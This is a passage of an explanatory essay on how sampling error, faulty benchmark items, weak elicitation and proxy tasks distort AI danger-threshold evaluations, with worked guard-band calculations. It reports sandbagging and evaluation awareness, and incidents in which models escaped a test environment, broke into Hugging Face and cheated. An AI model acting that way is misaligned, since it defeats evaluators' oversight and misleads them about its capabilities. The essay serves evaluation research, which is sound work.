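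OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 of the benchmark's 731 tasks broken, while a separate team of engineers found 249. The best model had passed 80.3% of the tasks. Even by the lower count, only 73% were sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Some of the broken tasks have tests too weak to catch an incomplete solution. The forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a separate audit that found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable.

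Even careful experts make such mistakes. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of the benchmark's research-level maths problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. Scores rose, but Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the ranking of models stayed similar. Faulty items therefore matter more for thresholds than for leaderboards. If they lower every model's score by about 15 points, the order stays the same, but a model that should pass a threshold can fail it.

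The effect on a single model is harder to establish. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a consultancy's blog post, reports that GPT-5.5 scored about 35% on the hardest tier before the update and 72.5% after it, and attributes most of the rise to the corrections. Those scores correspond to about 17 of the original 48 private problems and about 30 of the 41 that remained, an increase of about 13. Epoch corrected only 12 problems in that tier, so the corrections could explain nearly all of the rise only if GPT-5.5 had failed all 12 before the update and solved all 12 after it. Different settings or chance may also have contributed.

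### Models that recognise tests

A model that recognises a test could underperform on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that a model's *evaluation awareness*, the rate at which it recognised it was being tested, rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run.

Recognising a test doesn't by itself lower a model's score. But suppose a model could complete 55% of a set of dangerous tasks, recognised 20.6% of them as tests and deliberately failed those. It would score about 44%. With 1,000 tasks, the 95% interval would be roughly 41% to 47%, so an evaluator using a 50% threshold would clear the model. As with Volkswagen's cars, a larger sample wouldn't correct the error.

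In later incidents, models raised their scores by cheating. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in a cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their test environment and broken into another company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, adds that models in training had cheated together weeks earlier, when some of their tasks were accidentally impossible. Faulty items can therefore change how a model behaves as well as how a grader marks it. METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol showed how much a score can depend on how evaluators treat cheating.

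*Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report by the industry group Frontier Model Forum, advises evaluators to check whether a low score comes from lack of ability, refusals or sandbagging. Charnock and colleagues think access to a model's written reasoning can help with this. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning, so the lack of a mention is weak evidence that the model didn't recognise the test.

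### From a test score to real harm

Tests of dangerous capabilities usually rely on a *proxy*, a safer task that should require similar abilities. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. If 20% of the internet-only group had succeeded, about 54% of the group with the model would have. The inconclusive laboratory trial with 153 novices doesn't contradict this, because writing a plan is a different task from carrying it out.

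CSIS suggests measuring how close a model brings a particular person or group to a particular harm. A written plan may be much more useful to someone with a laboratory than to someone without one, so a single score can't represent the danger from both.

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes two kinds of test that address this problem. A *bottleneck assessment* checks whether a model can provide a skill that experts think an attacker would otherwise lack. Its value depends on whether the experts have identified a real obstacle. In a *threat simulation*, people carry out a large part of a harmless version of the attack. This requires fewer assumptions but costs more and usually involves fewer participants.

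A threshold on a proxy measure is uncertain if experts are unsure which score marks the start of danger. Suppose they think that a model becomes dangerous at a score of about 50% on a written test, but their uncertainty about that figure has a standard deviation of 8 points. A test of 400 items adds a standard error of 2.5 points. If the two errors are independent, the combined uncertainty is √(8² + 2.5²), or 8.4 points. Even with unlimited items, it would still be 8 points. Further research on how test scores relate to what people can do would reduce that remaining uncertainty.

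### Measuring systematic error

None of this is a good reason to ignore sampling error. Evaluators can calculate a confidence interval in seconds from results they already have, whereas finding faulty items or building a better harness can take months. Tests with ten attempts also have large sampling errors, whatever their other flaws.

Evaluators also need sampling statistics to measure systematic error. Suppose a model answers the same items with two harnesses and scores 6 points higher with the second. If the results differ on 20% of the items, the 95% interval for the gap is about 2 to 10 points with 400 items. With 100 items it is about −3 to 15, so the evaluator couldn't be confident that the second harness helped.

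Varying the harness, prompts and computing budget shows how much the score depends on them, and a report should give the full range of scores. For a danger threshold, the highest score is usually the most relevant, though evaluators should confirm it on fresh items. The range is only a lower limit on the possible error, since an attacker might find a better method than any the evaluators tried. Reviewers can estimate the share of faulty items by checking a random sample of all items, instead of only those that models fail.

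### Adding a 6-point allowance

An evaluator can allow for the remaining elicitation gap by widening the guard band. The earlier 400-item test, with a 50% danger threshold and a 2.5-point standard error, needs a guard band of 1.645 × 2.5, or 4.1 points, for sampling error alone. Suppose earlier experiments suggest that the routine set-up also lowers scores by up to 6 points. The evaluator should add the two:

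highest passing score = 50 − 6 − 4.1 = 39.9%

On 400 items, this means 159 successes or fewer.

Poor elicitation always lowers the score, so the two margins can't be combined as if both were random. Doing so gives √(4.1² + 6²), or only 7.3 points, because the formula assumes that the errors are independent and that each is as likely to raise the score as to lower it, so they partly cancel out. The table shows what happens to a model whose true rate is 50% with good elicitation but 44% with the evaluator's set-up.

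| Treatment of the 6 points | Highest passing score, 400 items | False clearance, 400 items | False clearance, 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 45.75% | 78% | Practically always |
| Combined as if random | 42.5% | 29% | 46% |
| Added as a shift | 39.75% | 5% | 5% |

Combining the margins as if both were random makes the larger test worse. As the sampling error shrinks, the total margin falls towards 6 points and the cut-off approaches 44%, this model's average score, so the model's chance of clearing the cut-off approaches one half.

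The 6 points may be an estimate too. If they come from a separate comparison of harnesses with a standard error of 2.2 points, the evaluator can combine that error with the test's own standard error of 2.5 points, which gives 3.3 points. The guard band is then 6 + 1.645 × 3.3, or about 11.5 points, and the highest passing score is 38.5%.

With the 6-point allowance, a model with a true success rate of 45% would pass only about 2% of the time, compared with 64% without it, even if the evaluator tested it with excellent tools. Adding more items can't reduce the allowance, but better elicitation can. If a developer shows that its set-up underestimates the success rate by at most 2 points, the highest passing score rises to about 44%, which gives developers a reason to test properly.

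In this example, the elicitation allowance is larger than the sampling margin on any test with more than about 190 items. But an allowance is practical only when the gap between harnesses is fairly small. With a 36-point gap, a model would have to score below 14% to pass a test with a 50% threshold. The evaluator should then use the stronger harness instead of adjusting the result from the weaker one.

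### False precision and easy tests

A numerical standard could still do harm by making results look more precise than they are. A failure rate of "4.2%, plus or minus 0.6" looks scientific even if a fifth of the items are faulty. The 6-point elicitation allowance is partly a judgement, and including it in a formula may make it look like a measurement. But developers already publish scores to a tenth of a percentage point, so leaving out the margins wouldn't prevent false precision. Reporting the sampling margin and the elicitation allowance separately, with reasons for the allowance, would at least show readers which part relies on judgement.

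A more serious risk is that developers will choose tests because they give narrow confidence intervals. A quiz with 1,000 questions has a standard error of at most 1.6 points and costs little to run. A realistic exercise with 50 tasks has a standard error of about 7 points and may take weeks. If a standard only limits the width of the interval, developers have a strong incentive to use the quiz, even if it reveals much less about the danger.

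Counting the uncertainty of the proxy would reduce that incentive. Suppose experts put the standard deviation of the link between score and danger at 15 points for the quiz and 5 for the exercise. The combined uncertainty is then about 15 points for the quiz and 9 for the exercise, so the exercise is better evidence even though it is the smaller test. Experts might disagree about these figures, and a developer could commission favourable estimates. The worry about easy tests is therefore a good argument against a standard that specifies only a sample size or an interval width, but a weaker one against a standard that sets a tolerated risk of false clearance, because that risk is meaningful only once the developer has justified the test's relevance.
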